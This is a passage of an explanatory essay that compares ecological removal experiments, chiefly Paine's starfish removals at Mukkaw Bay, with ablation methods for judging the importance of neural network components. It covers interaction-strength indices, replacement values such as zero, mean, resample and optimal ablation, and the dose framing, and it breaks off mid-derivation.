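# Ecological removal experiments and what they teach about ablation as a measure of importance in neural networks

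## Removing species from a shore and components from a network

In a removal experiment, researchers take one part out of a working system and compare what happens next with a system that still has the part. Ecologists have removed species from natural communities since the 1960s to learn what each species does there. Researchers who study artificial neural networks use a similar method, called ablation, in which they cancel the contribution of one component, such as a single artificial neuron, and measure how much worse the network performs. People in both fields commonly treat the size of the damage as the importance of the missing part. Ecologists have had some sixty years to learn when that inference is wrong, and their best-known case involves a starfish.

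### The starfish at Mukkaw Bay

In the early 1960s most community ecologists thought that competition structured natural communities. *Robert T. Paine* (Power, Estes and colleagues, 2018), a memoir of the American ecologist who did much to change that view, describes how researchers looked for slight differences in the diets or habitats of similar species and took these as evidence that the species could coexist because they had divided up the resources. Many also expected diversity to make a community stable, since one species could take over another's role when conditions changed. Paine distrusted conclusions drawn from observation alone, because too many explanations fit the same pattern, and he thought ecologists had to intervene. *Revisiting Paine’s 1966 Sea Star Removal Experiment* (Lafferty and Suchanek, 2016) recounts that Joseph Connell had already done so with cages on a Scottish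 shore, and had shown that predatory snails reduce competition between barnacles.

*Food Web Complexity and Species Diversity* (Paine, 1966) reports an experiment Paine ran at Mukkaw Bay, on the coast of Washington State. The rocks between the tide lines carry mussels, barnacles, seaweeds and grazing animals such as limpets, along with a large predatory starfish, *Pisaster ochraceus*. Most of these species need a surface to hold on to, and bare rock is scarce. Paine hypothesised that predators keep the number of species high by stopping any one species from taking all the space. From June 1963 he kept a stretch of shore about eight metres long and two metres in vertical extent free of *Pisaster* by levering the animals off with a crowbar and throwing them into the sea. He left an adjacent stretch alone as a control. At irregular intervals he ran lines across both stretches and counted the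 larger invertebrates and the algae.

The control stretch looked the same throughout. On the cleared stretch, acorn barnacles had taken 60 to 80 percent of the available space by September. By the following June, small, fast-growing mussels and goose-necked barnacles were crowding out the acorn barnacles. Most of the algae had disappeared or were disappearing for lack of space on the rock, and the chitons (flat grazing molluscs) and larger limpets had moved away. The number of species fell from 15 to eight. Paine expected mussels to dominate the stretch eventually, but noted that it had not yet reached an equilibrium.

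Some of the species that declined were never prey of the starfish *Pisaster*. A sponge and the sea slug that feeds on it were displaced from the stretch cleared of starfish, and anemones became less dense there. The starfish had helped these species by eating their competitors for space.

Paine's *Intertidal community structure* (1974) reported that the mussels at Mukkaw Bay had advanced 0.85 metres down the shore in five years, while those on two adjacent control sites had not moved. He repeated the removal on Tatoosh Island, off the same coast, where the mussels advanced by as much as 1.93 metres in three years. The two sites differed after the removals stopped. At Mukkaw Bay the mussels stayed because, as Power and colleagues explain, they had grown too large for starfish to eat. On Tatoosh, Paine let the starfish return in 1995, after 25 years, and the mussels were losing ground by the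 time Scientific American published *The Man Whose Dynasty Changed Ecology* (2013).

Paine's feeding records suggest why ecologists came to trust removal experiments above other tests. He logged 1,049 items of *Pisaster* food. The starfish ate many barnacles but got only about a third as many calories from them as from either mussels or one species of chiton. Both figures describe its diet accurately, but an observer could not have worked out from either that the shore would lose about half of its counted species without the starfish. In *Challenges in the Quest for Keystones* (1996), Power, Tilman and colleagues, including Paine, called experimental removal "the most convincing way of determining interaction strength", meaning how strongly one species affects another. They found Paine's 1966 work compelling because it combined an experiment with a comparison of shores. Paine had also surveyed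 a shore in the northern Gulf of California, where another starfish heads a food web of 45 species, and one in Costa Rica, where he found no comparable predator and only eight species, with small mussels and barnacles covering most of the rock. The comparison is weaker than the experiment because the Costa Rican data came from five days of observation and the three coasts differ in much besides their starfish.

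The experiment was modest given how influential it became. Lafferty and Suchanek count more than 2,900 citations of the 1966 article, mostly for a preliminary field experiment that takes up a single page, and Paine told them it had been "a rush job characteristic of an eager assistant professor". Cottee-Jones and Whittaker (2012), in *The keystone species concept*, point out that he worked on one short piece of shoreline, without replication, and removed no other species there. The later work on Tatoosh partly answers the complaint about replication. The lack of other removals is a harder problem, because a claim that *Pisaster* matters more than its neighbours needs evidence from removing the neighbours too. Paine made that claim in 1969, when he called such a species the keystone of its community. Mills, Soule and Doak (1993), in *The Keystone-Species Concept in Ecology and Conservation*,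 found the term poorly defined, and ecologists still dispute it.

Paine's count, which fell from 15 species to eight, covered species that hold space on the rock itself. He noted in 1966 that he had no data on the smallest animals, and Lafferty and Suchanek supply those data. Mussel beds house animals that attach to the shells, crawl between them or live in the silt underneath. When the animals living on or among the rock's occupants are included, there are about 45 species with starfish present and more than 300 in the mussel bed that forms without them. Removing starfish therefore lowers one count of diversity and raises the other, so the claim that "starfish maintain diversity" holds only for the species that occupy the rock itself.

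### The parts of a transformer language model

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research, as studying a trained network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. They divide its methods into those that only observe a network and those that intervene in it, and the methods of ecology could be divided the same way. Many of the networks studied are transformers, the design behind current language models.

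A language model takes in a text and gives a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Inside the model, each token in the text has its own long list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers, a dozen in a small model and many more in a large one. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. In outline:

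stream after a layer = stream before it + outputs of the attention heads + output of the MLP

An attention head carries information from one position in the text to another. For each token, it computes weights over the tokens available to it, then adds a weighted mixture of information from those positions to that token's stream. A layer has several heads working in parallel. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) notes that this modular design lets a researcher disable one head while the others keep functioning.

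The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It consists of neurons, often thousands per layer. Each neuron computes a single number from the stream, its activation, then multiplies a fixed pattern by that number and adds the result to the stream. Here, a component is any part a researcher can remove separately, whether a neuron, a head or a whole layer.

After the last layer, the model turns the stream at the final position into one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. To get probabilities, it raises the number *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of the results. Suppose the text is "The capital of France is", and the logit is 14 for "Paris" and 11 for "Rome". The logit difference between the right and wrong answers is then 3, and the model gives "Paris" about 20 times the probability of "Rome", since *e*³ is roughly 20. Researchers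 often measure damage by the fall in this difference, because it stays the same when both logits rise or fall by the same amount.

Later components compute their outputs from the sum in the residual stream. If a researcher removes what an early head adds to that sum, the later components receive a different input and may change their outputs, much as the mussels responded to the removal of another species.

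### Ablation and the claims that rest on it

Ablating a component means removing its contribution, either by overwriting its output while the model runs or by editing its weights, the numbers the network learned in training. Zero ablation replaces the output with zero. Mean ablation replaces it with the component's average output over many inputs, and resample ablation replaces it with the component's output on some other input. The choice of replacement can change the result considerably.

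Activation patching is closely related to ablation. The researcher replaces a component's output on one input with its output on a second, chosen input, and checks whether the model's answer shifts towards the answer for the second input. Suppose the researcher takes an attention head's output on "The capital of Italy is" and inserts it into the model's run on "The capital of France is". If the answer shifts towards "Rome", the head probably carries information about the country.

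Researchers usually move quickly from seeing that a component's removal does damage to calling the component important. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) states that if ablating a neuron significantly harms performance on a task, researchers consider the neuron causally important for that task. Kadem and Zheng describe the same reasoning for attention heads, and the history they give partly resembles Paine's complaint about observation. Early researchers looked at attention weights and assumed that a token with a high weight must matter to the model's decision. Then Serrano and Smith showed in 2019 that removing high-attention tokens often changed very little, while removing low-attention tokens sometimes ruined the prediction. Because the weights were a poor guide to what the model used, researchers turned to ablation for causal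 evidence.

Also in 2019, Michel and colleagues ablated attention heads in BERT, a transformer that Google had trained to fill in missing words. Kadem and Zheng describe the procedure, which sets one head's output to zero, measures the drop in accuracy, restores the head, and repeats this for all 144 heads. Most heads contributed very little by this measure, including some with high attention weights. Claims about importance usually take this form, ranking the parts of a network by the harm done when each is removed alone.

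Researchers still argue this way. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) examines a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. Two heads in its first layer concentrate their attention about equally sharply, but only one of them does much damage when ablated, and the paper concludes that selective attention is not enough to make a head necessary. This is good evidence against inferring a head's importance from its attention. It is less certain that the other head is unimportant, since a small drop in performance can mean either that a head does nothing useful or that another part of the network does the same work.

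### When the remaining parts respond

Díaz, Symstad and colleagues (2003), in *Functional diversity revealed by removal experiments*, a review mainly about plants, write that the effect of a removal combines at least three things: the loss of the organism, the response of the other organisms to that loss, and the act of removal itself. Most researchers want to know the effect of the loss, but they measure the combined effect.

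After the starfish *Pisaster* was removed at Mukkaw Bay, a predatory snail of the genus *Thais* became 10 to 20 times as dense on that stretch of shore. Paine saw no apparent effect on diversity, though he had no doubt that the snails slowed the mussels down. A snail drills into one barnacle at a time and leaves the empty husk on the rock, whereas a starfish can take 20 to 60 barnacles at once and clear a patch. If the snails had been as good at clearing rock as the starfish, the species count would have fallen less, perhaps hardly at all, and *Pisaster* would have looked unimportant even though its effect on the intact shore was exactly the same.

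Something like this happens in language models. After an ablation, other components often appear to compensate, which researchers call self-repair, though its mechanism is disputed (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, 2026). *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) concludes that a component's causal importance depends on what else remains available. If the remaining parts respond to a removal, does the damage still measure the importance of what was removed?

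*Causal Abstraction* (2023) likens ablation to lesion studies in neuroscience, which use damage to a brain region to reveal its function. The full comparison with ecology is this report's own and must account for two large differences.

Species reproduce and die, and the mussels took over Paine's shore by settling and growing on it over years. The weights of a trained network stay fixed during an ablation, as they did in the experiments of *Conditional Co-Ablation*. If a later head changes its output after an ablation, it is applying the same rule to a changed input. The whole response happens within a single run of the model. In a different kind of experiment, a researcher can train the network further after removing a part, and it may then adapt more as a community does.

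The other difference is an advantage of working with a network. A researcher can copy it, run the intact and ablated versions on the same sentence, and measure every internal number in both, so any discrepancy beyond rounding error comes from the ablation. Paine had to compare the cleared shore with a neighbouring piece that was similar but not identical, and at Mukkaw Bay he could not restore the old community just by letting the starfish return. A researcher can also test all of BERT's heads one at a time with 144 tests per task. Power, Tilman and colleagues judged an exhaustive set of removals, with species taken out both singly and in combination, to be out of reach in most natural communities. The network comparison is exact only for the inputs the researcher ran, which are a small sample of the text a model could receive.

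## The argument from removal to importance, and four meanings of importance

Whether damage still measures a part's importance when the other parts respond to its removal depends on what "importance" means. Researchers use the word for at least four quantities: what a part contributes while the whole system is running, what the system loses when the part is removed, the part's effect relative to its size or number (such as the effect per animal or per neuron), and what the part could do if another part failed. A hospital's spare generator is important in the last sense because it could supply power if the mains failed.

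### One system, four rankings

In an invented example, a system's output is the sum of what its parts supply. Part A supplies 50, B 30 and C 20, for a total of 100. Part D supplies nothing while A is running, but 45 if A stops. The parts also differ in size, which could stand for the number of neurons in a group or animals in a population.

| Part | Size | Contribution in the intact system | Loss when removed alone | Loss per unit of size | Extra output if another part fails |
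|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 50 | 5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 30 | 30 | 3 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 20 | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| D | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 45 |

A contributes the most, removing B does the most harm, C has the largest effect for its size, and D has the most spare capacity. Removing A lowers output by only 5 because D makes up 45 of the missing 50. A researcher who removed the parts one at a time would rank them B, C, A, D. This ranking orders the losses correctly, but it puts A, the largest contributor, third and D last, even though the system would lose half its output if A failed and D were not there.

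### Measuring the strength of a species

In 1972, the ecologist Robert MacArthur defined a strong interactor as a species whose "removal would produce a dramatic effect" (quoted by Mills and colleagues). Under this definition, the result of a removal cannot misrepresent a species' strength, because strength is defined by that result. But the definition has no scale and doesn't account for how many animals the researcher removed.

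Paine published a finer measure in 1992. It concerns one consumer and its food, and it divides the effect by the number of consumers:

interaction strength = (food with consumers − food without) ÷ (food without × number of consumers)

Suppose a plot has 100 young kelps when there are no grazers and 40 when there are five. The index is (40 − 100) ÷ (100 × 5), or −0.12, so each grazer reduces the number of kelps by 12 percent of the number without grazers.

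Paine applied the index to seven species of invertebrate that graze on young kelp on a rocky shore. He stocked experimental plots with known numbers of grazers and, as Power and colleagues report, measured the effects eight months later. Only two of the seven species strongly affected the brown algae, which are the grazers' main food and also change the habitat for everything else. Paine described the pattern as "a few strong interactions embedded in a majority of negligible effects". Mills and colleagues thought it was too early to generalise, because he had studied one kind of interaction and only some of the grazers in one community. They added that two out of seven is 29 percent, which a reader could just as well consider a large share.

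Even in this simple design the index does not isolate a property of the grazer. Novak and Wootton (2010), in *Using experimental indices to quantify the strength of species interactions*, worked out what it measures if the food grows and the consumers eat in the simplest standard way:

rate of change of the food = rN(1 − N/K) − aNP

Here N is the amount of food, P the number of consumers, r the growth rate of the food, K the amount at which it stops growing on its own, and a the rate at which one consumer eats it. Setting the rate of change to zero gives a steady food level of K without consumers and K(1 − aP/r) with them. When we put these two values into Paine's formula, K and P cancel, leaving −a/r. A grazer therefore has a smaller measured effect on a fast-growing alga than on a slow-growing one if a is the same for both.

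This matters little when comparing several grazers on one food, and Paine's plots contained almost nothing but a single dominant kelp. The derivation also sets conditions that are harder to meet. It assumes that the consumer and its food interact in isolation, that the food has reached its steady level, and that no new food arrives from outside. Novak and Wootton consider the index unsuitable where prey drift in from elsewhere, as the young of many shore species do.

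Dividing by the number of animals can also change which species looks important. In *Community-wide distribution of predator–prey interaction strength in kelp forests*, Sala and Graham (2002) put eight grazer species into aquaria with slides covered in microscopic young kelp and counted the surviving kelp over three weeks. They used a related index and predicted the rates of 37 more species from body weight. The strongest grazer per animal was a large snail, *Lithopoma undosum*, which removed about 1.5 percent of the young kelp in a square metre each day. A much smaller snail, *Tegula eiseni*, had a predicted rate of 0.9 percent, but the forest has about 22 of them per square metre and only 0.18 *Lithopoma undosum*. Multiplying by these densities gives a daily loss of 19.7 percent to the small snail and 0.28 percent to the large one, which reverses the order and widens the gap to a factor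 of 70.

The densities came from different places and years, so the factor is rough, but no plausible error would restore the original order. Wootton (1997), in *Estimates and Tests of Per-Capita Interaction Strength*, had already distinguished the interaction strength of one individual from the impact of the whole species. Novak and Wootton recommend comparing individual strengths when studying pairs of species, and multiplying by abundance when asking which of several predators affects one prey the most. They note that a very rare predator can get a huge score per animal simply because the formula divides by its abundance.

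Sala and Graham found about as many strong grazers as weak ones, which counts against treating Paine's pattern as general, but most other work agrees with Paine. In *Interaction strengths in food webs*, Berlow, Neutel and colleagues (2004) list eleven kinds of measure that ecologists have called interaction strength, and note that many of them yield a few strong interactions and many weak ones. They warn, though, that a species that is strong on one measure need not be strong on another. For example, the energy flow from a prey species to its predator may be large even though the predator does little to reduce the prey's numbers.

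Berlow and colleagues divide the measures into two groups. Some describe a single link, for example how fast one predator can eat one prey. Others describe how the whole system responds to a change. Most field experiments produce the second kind, even when the researcher is interested in only one link.

### Measuring the strength of a component

In neural networks, too, the loss after an ablation reflects the response of the whole system. The closest measure of a single link is a component's direct contribution to the logits, which a researcher can calculate without removing anything.

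The calculation is possible because the residual stream is a sum. To produce the logits, the model multiplies the final stream by a fixed table of weights, and multiplying a sum gives the same result as multiplying each term and adding the results. The researcher can therefore multiply one head's output by the table to find how much it adds to each token's logit. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka describe the related logit lens, which applies the same multiplication to the whole stream at an earlier layer. If a head adds 2 to the logit for "Paris" and 0.5 to the logit for "Rome", it directly supplies 1.5 of the difference between them. Most transformers also rescale the stream just before this step by a factor that depends on all the components together, so the shares add up only if the researcher holds that factor fixed.

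The calculation removes nothing, so other components have nothing to compensate for. But direct contribution is only part of what a component contributes in the intact model, because it leaves out effects through later components. Suppose an early head copies the word "France" to the last position, and a later MLP uses it to raise the logit for "Paris". The early head's direct contribution to that logit may be zero, even though the answer depends on the head.

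Paine's division by number also has a counterpart in networks. Ablating a whole MLP layer may do more damage than ablating a single head, but the layer may also contain many times as many weights. A researcher would divide the damage by the number of weights or neurons to find which components contribute most for their size, but would use the undivided damage to find which ones the model can do without.

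Interpretability researchers also distinguish necessity from sufficiency. A component is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it, and a set of components is sufficient if the behaviour survives when everything else is ablated. Kadem and Zheng point out that ablation studies mostly test necessity. Causal scrubbing, which Kowalska and Kwaśnicka describe, comes closer to testing sufficiency. The researcher states which components and pathways are supposed to produce the behaviour, replaces the rest with values from other inputs, and checks whether the output stays the same.

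Neither property implies the other. Suppose the invented system must supply at least 75 to do its job. Only B is necessary, because removing it lowers the output to 70, while removing any other single part leaves the output at 80 or more. But B is not sufficient, since it supplies only 30 alone. A and B together supply 80, so A belongs to a sufficient pair even though it is not necessary.

### From damage to importance, one premise at a time

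Suppose importance means what the part contributes in the intact system. A researcher who removes the part and sees the outcome fall by some amount can take that amount as the part's importance if four things are true:

1. The removal takes out the part and does nothing else.
2. The remaining parts go on as before.
3. The part's effect does not depend on which other parts are present.
4. The outcome and the situations tested stand for those in the claim.

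A claim about loss alone needs fewer premises. "The system loses 5 when A is removed" is true however D responds, as long as the removal was clean and the test was representative. The premises about the other parts matter when someone infers from this loss that A was contributing 5.

A perfectly clean removal is hard to achieve. An ecologist who clears a patch of shore also tramples it. Kadem and Zheng warn that replacing a head's output can push a network into states that never occur in normal running, so that some of the damage comes from those states rather than from the head's absence.

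Neuropsychologists call the premise that the remaining parts work as they did before the damage the "locality assumption". Farah (1994), in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*, observed that researchers who study patients with brain damage generally make this assumption, and argued against relying on it. Crusio (1997), in *Neuropsychological inference using a microphrenological approach does not need a locality assumption*, wrote that the assumption more or less equates the function of a damaged structure with the defects that the damaged brain shows.

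A change in the remaining parts can also be what the experiment is meant to measure. At Mukkaw Bay, Paine was looking for the spread of the mussels, and he had to let it happen to learn the net effect of the starfish. If he had instead wanted to learn how fast starfish eat mussels, he would have had to keep the rest of the shore constant, including the number of predatory snails, which rose after the removal.

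Kadem and Zheng use the name "component independence" for the premise about which other parts are present, and say that it often fails in neural networks. It can fail even when locality holds, though the two are easy to confuse. For example, two heads might each add 3 to the logit of the right answer, in a model whose other components put the wrong answer ahead by 2. The right answer leads by 4 with both heads and by 1 with either head alone, so the model still answers correctly after losing one. Removing both leaves the right answer behind by 2, and the model gets the answer wrong.

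Each head here writes exactly the same numbers whether or not the other is present, so neither compensates for the other's removal, and locality holds. But independence fails when the outcome is accuracy, because ablating a head has no effect if its partner is present and makes the answer wrong if its partner is absent. If the researcher measures the logit difference instead, each head contributes 3 in every combination, and independence holds too.

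In the system with parts A to D, locality and independence both fail. D changes what it supplies when A is removed, and removing A lowers the outcome by 5 if D is present and by 50 if D is absent. The two assumptions usually fail together when a remaining part responds in a way that affects the outcome, because an absent part cannot respond. To test locality in a network, a researcher compares the outputs of the other components with and without the ablation. To test independence, the researcher has to remove other components too.

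The hardest question is often whether the test represents the claim. Sala and Graham's figures for a small sea urchin, *Lytechinus anamesus*, suggest how much the setting can matter. At its average density in the kelp forests they considered, the urchin removes about 0.001 percent of the young kelp per day. Other researchers had found local aggregations of 60 urchins per square metre, and at that density the same rate per animal predicts a loss of 34 percent per day. Removing the urchins from an average patch of seabed would make them look irrelevant, while removing them from one of the aggregations might make them look like the main grazer.

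Kadem and Zheng describe a similar problem with attention heads. Different performance measures can rank the same heads differently, and a head that a model needs on one dataset may be redundant on another. An ablation score therefore describes a component's importance only for a particular task, measure and set of inputs. A general claim about the component needs evidence from more than one task, measure and set of inputs.

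### Why damage is good evidence

The case for ablation does not need all of these demanding premises. Suppose a neuron is active whenever a model answers a geography question correctly. The neuron may help produce the answers, or it may respond to the same words as the neurons that do produce them and have no effect of its own. The correlation is the same in both cases, however many questions a researcher runs.

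Ablation can separate them. The researcher changes the neuron's output and leaves the input and all the weights alone, so if the answer changes, the change in the neuron caused it. A hidden common cause cannot explain the result, because the researcher, not the text, set the neuron's value. Kadem and Zheng conclude that if removing a head lowers performance, the head must have contributed causally, and they regard ablation as the strongest method available for testing explanations of this kind. Novak and Wootton criticize how ecologists turn experiments into indices, but they also hold that few methods rival a manipulative experiment for showing that one species affects another.

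This conclusion holds even when locality and independence fail. If performance falls despite compensation by other components, the head made a difference that they could not fully make up for. If the head's effect depends on other components, it still made a difference when they were present. The researcher only has to rule out that the act of removal itself caused the damage. A general disturbance from removal is a less likely explanation if the model gets worse at geography questions but not at arithmetic or grammar. The researcher can also ablate other heads of the same size in the same way and compare the results.

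So damage after a clean ablation is good evidence that the component made a causal difference on the inputs tested. It is weaker evidence about how large the contribution was, as part A illustrates, and about what the component does. Removing a head that carries the name of the country could cause as much damage as removing one that merely keeps the stream within its usual range.

### Why a lack of damage proves much less

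A component may have contributed to a system even if removing it does no damage. If D could supply 50 instead of 45, removing A would not reduce the output, even though A had been supplying half of it. In the example of the two heads, a researcher who ablated each one separately would find both dispensable, even though the model needs at least one of them to answer correctly. To infer from a lack of damage that a component contributed nothing, a researcher needs locality, independence and a measure that would have detected the contribution.

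Accuracy is often too coarse to show the effect of removing a component. If the right answer's lead falls from 4 to 1, accuracy stays the same. An average over thousands of sentences can also hide serious damage to the few that contain a rare construction, if the component matters only for those. In field experiments, noise can hide an effect. Sala and Graham cite a definition that counts an effect as weak when adding or removing a species causes no "statistically discernible" change in the average abundance of another. With only a handful of plots on a variable shore, an ecologist can easily miss a large effect.

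Ecologists who compared many such measures became cautious about dismissing species with weak effects. Berlow and colleagues advise against inferring that a species with a weak effect on one measure is unimportant on all of them. Sala and Graham mention theoretical work in which removing a species thought to interact weakly sometimes drives others to extinction.

The same caution applies to the single-head ablations of BERT. They are good evidence that the model can spare almost any one head on the tasks that Michel and colleagues tested, but they do not show that most of the heads were idle or that the model could lose all of those heads at once.

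## What a removal puts in the part's place

Inferring a part's importance from the damage caused by removing it assumes that the removal does nothing else. But an ecologist who fences deer out of a meadow may also keep out rabbits. A researcher who ablates a component has to replace its output with some number, and that number can cause damage itself.

### Fences, cages and their controls

Paine could lever starfish off the rock one at a time, but most animals are too mobile or too numerous for that, so ecologists usually put a fence or cage around a plot instead. In their review of keystone species, Power and colleagues point out that such a barrier may shut out several species that feed in similar ways. If the plot then changes dramatically, the ecologist can't tell whether one of those species had kept the community in its old state or several had together. In one study of mudflats and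 mussel beds, researchers could manipulate predators such as shorebirds only as groups. Power and colleagues recommend removing species one by one where possible, and combining the results with observations of what each animal eats, how fast it eats and how it copes with different conditions.

The barrier may also change the plot itself. A cage on a shore, for instance, shades the rock and slows the water. Ecologists can control for this with, for example, a cage whose open sides let predators in. Suppose an open plot has 40 young mussels, a closed cage has 100 and an open-sided cage has 60. Comparing the closed cage with the open plot would suggest that predators eat 60 mussels. The open-sided cage suggests that the structure alone accounts for 20 of these and the predators for 40. This holds only if the two cages shade the rock and slow the water about equally, which they may not, because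 gaps large enough for a predator also let in more light and water.

A control of this kind can't help when the apparatus changes the strength of the effect under study. Díaz and colleagues discuss experiments in which ecologists sowed grassland plots with different mixtures of plants, often with herbivores fenced out. Some of the extra growth in the more diverse plots probably came from legumes, which add nitrogen to the soil. But when fences kept deer out of a similar natural grassland, a native legume's share of the plant biomass rose fivefold. Total plant biomass also rose, and soil nitrogen was higher after 13 years. Results from the sown plots may therefore overestimate how much legumes help other plants in a meadow with deer. Comparing one fenced plot with another would not reveal this, because neither has deer.

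### Four values to put in a component's place

Researchers don't need a fence to keep an ablated component out, but they must replace its output with some value, because later components read a sum that includes it. Even setting the output to zero is a choice of value. Each of the four common replacements tests something slightly different.

In an invented example, an attention head writes 12 to one place in the residual stream when the text is about France and 8 when it is about Italy. A later MLP has learned to raise the logit for "Paris" when that value is above 10 and the logit for "Rome" when it is below 10.

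Zero ablation tests what happens if the head adds nothing. The head's normal values lie 2 away from the dividing line, whereas 0 lies 10 away. The MLP never received such a number in training and may respond in ways unrelated to France or Italy, for instance by raising the logit of some other word. The replacement value causes any such damage, but the researcher would wrongly count it towards the head's importance. Li and Subramani (2026) note in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* that zero is not inherently a neutral state for a component. It is a natural value for a neuron that is inactive on most inputs, but not for a head like this one.

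Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a reference set of inputs, which the researcher has to choose. Suppose a head outputs 12 for texts about France and 8 for texts about Italy. If the reference set is split evenly between the two, the average is 10. The MLP then receives a number near its usual range, but the number no longer depends on which country the text is about. Mean ablation therefore tests how much the model relies on the head's output changing from one input to the next. The result depends on the reference set. If 90 percent of the texts were about France, the average would be 11.6, and the ablated head's output would still be close to its value for France. The average may also be a value that the component never produces, as 10 is here.

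Resample ablation replaces a head's output with its output on another text, so the replacement is always a value the head really produces. It tests how much the model relies on the head responding to this particular input. If the other text is also about France, nothing changes, so researchers average over many draws. If it is about Italy, the model loses the right signal and receives a wrong one, so the damage includes the effect of misleading information, which may be worse than having none. Other heads may still be signalling France, so the combination of values can be unnatural even though each one is normal.

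Maximilian Li and Lucas Janson proposed the fourth method, optimal ablation, in 2024. The researcher replaces the component's output with the constant that minimises the model's loss, the measure of error used in training. This tests how well the model can do when the component gives the same output for every input. Zero and the overall average are also constants, so the best constant can't increase the loss more than either of them on the inputs used to find it. Optimal ablation therefore avoids as much damage from an unnatural value as any constant can. But it takes a separate search for every component or set of components, and it can understate a component's importance. If most of the questions concern France, the best constant might be 12, which amounts to always guessing "Paris". The head would then look nearly useless, because that guess is usually right.

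### Ablations as doses

Ahmad and colleagues put these replacements on a common scale. They take two inputs that differ in one respect, such as a true statement and a false one with the same wording apart from a single fact, and record a component's value on each. The midpoint between the two values is *m*. The contrast, Δ, is the value on the partner input minus the value on the input the model is reading. They then set the component to

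a(λ) = m − λΔ/2

where λ is the dose. A dose of +1 leaves the component at its normal value, and a dose of −1 gives it the value from the partner input, as activation patching does. At 0 the component sits at the midpoint and favours neither input. Solving for λ gives the dose that any replacement value *v* delivers:

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

For the invented head, *m* is 10. Δ is 8 − 12, or −4, when the model reads about France, and +4 when it reads about Italy.

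| Replacement | Value | Dose on a text about France | Dose on a text about Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −5 | +5 |
| Mean of a balanced set | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Resample from a text about France | 12 | +1 | −1 |
| Resample from a text about Italy | 8 | −1 | +1 |

On a text about France, zero ablation pushes the head's output five times as far towards Italy as an ordinary text about Italy would. On a text about Italy, the same ablation makes the correct signal five times as strong. A researcher who averaged over both kinds of text might report moderate damage, even though the ablation ruined the answers about France and did not harm those about Italy.

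Removing every starfish from a shore takes the population to the bottom of its natural range, since some shores naturally have none, but setting a network component's output to zero can take it far outside its own.

Ahmad and colleagues measured doses in four language models, each with between seven and nine billion weights, on the task of classifying statements as true or false. They used roughly 480 to 600 pairs of statements per model, all of which the model classified correctly before any intervention. In each model they focused on the one or two neurons that contributed most to the classification. Zero ablation is neutral for such a neuron only if its midpoint is zero, and they note that specialised neurons like these rarely rest at zero.

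Mean ablation was neutral on average when the reference set had equal numbers of true and false statements, but often not for a particular pair. The formula divides by the contrast, so a small gap between the mean and a pair's own midpoint becomes a large dose if the neuron barely distinguishes the two statements. The largest dose from mean ablation had a magnitude of 5.1. Resampling from a balanced set of true and false statements is roughly a coin toss between doses of +1 and −1. An exact coin toss would have a variance of 1, but the measured variance was between 1.35 and 2.48, depending on the neuron.

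These differences matter because other components respond roughly in proportion to the dose when it is between +1 and −1. Two researchers who ablate the same neuron by different methods may get different results only because they gave it different doses. A researcher can use the formula to check the dose for each pair before ablating anything, or set every pair to its own midpoint. But the scale requires matched pairs, and Ahmad and colleagues tested it on only two tasks: the true-or-false verdicts, and one in which GPT-2 Small, an older language model from OpenAI, must identify which of two people in a sentence receives something. When there are more than two possible answers, one replacement can amount to a different dose for each later component that reads it.

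### Whether the choice of method changes the conclusion

If the replacement value matters this much, conclusions from zero ablation might change under another method. Li and Subramani checked this in a study of circuits, sets of components that researchers hold responsible for a particular behaviour. They asked whether a task uses the same components from one example to the next, and whether other tasks use them too. The study covered five language models and six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions.

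To find the circuits, they used two fast methods to estimate the effect of activation patching on every component. They kept the components that ranked in the top 10 percent on at least half of 1,000 examples. They then set the whole circuit to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples.

They also used a control much like the open-sided cage. Removing dozens of components is likely to hurt a model whichever ones they are. Li and Subramani therefore ablated a random set of other components as well, with the same number of heads and MLPs, and calculated

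necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) ÷ accuracy of the intact model

A value of zero means that losing the circuit was no worse than losing a random set of the same size and make-up.

The researchers repeated the experiments on the same circuits with mean ablation, replacing each output with its average over altered versions of the task's examples. For circuits made of heads and whole MLPs, the drops in accuracy under zero and mean ablation had a correlation of 0.97. Average necessity was 0.56 with zero ablation and 0.59 with mean ablation for circuits found by edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. For circuits found by relevance patching, it was 0.11 and 0.14. The method used to find the circuits affected average necessity far more than the choice between zero and mean ablation.

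The agreement was weaker for circuits made of individual neurons, with correlations of 0.86 and 0.80 for the two ways of finding them. The largest differences were in two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2, where necessity fell from 0.48 and 0.49 under zero ablation to 0.39 and 0.36 under mean ablation. The study's conclusions held in both cases, but the measured size of the effect in those models differed noticeably.

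This is good evidence that a broad conclusion can hold under both zero and mean ablation. It doesn't conflict with the dose results, because Li and Subramani removed many components at once and averaged over many examples, which may even out errors that would matter for a single neuron on a single pair of statements. They did not test resample or optimal ablation. The ranking of single heads could still change with the method even where the conclusion about a whole circuit does not.

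### Why patching and ablation disagree

Researchers often treat activation patching and ablation as tests of the same claim, and suspect self-repair when patching a component has a large effect but ablating it has a small one. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves that the two tests can give different results even when no other component responds.

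The proof uses a simplified network that chooses between two answers. It computes a score and gives one answer if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. Each component adds its level, which depends on the input, multiplied by a fixed weight:

score = weight × level + everything else

Suppose a researcher patches a component's level on input A into the network's run on input B. Everything else stays as it was on B, so it cancels out when we subtract the old score from the new one:

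change from patching = weight × (level on A − level on B)

If the researcher instead ablates the component on input B, its level there becomes zero:

change from ablation = −weight × level on B

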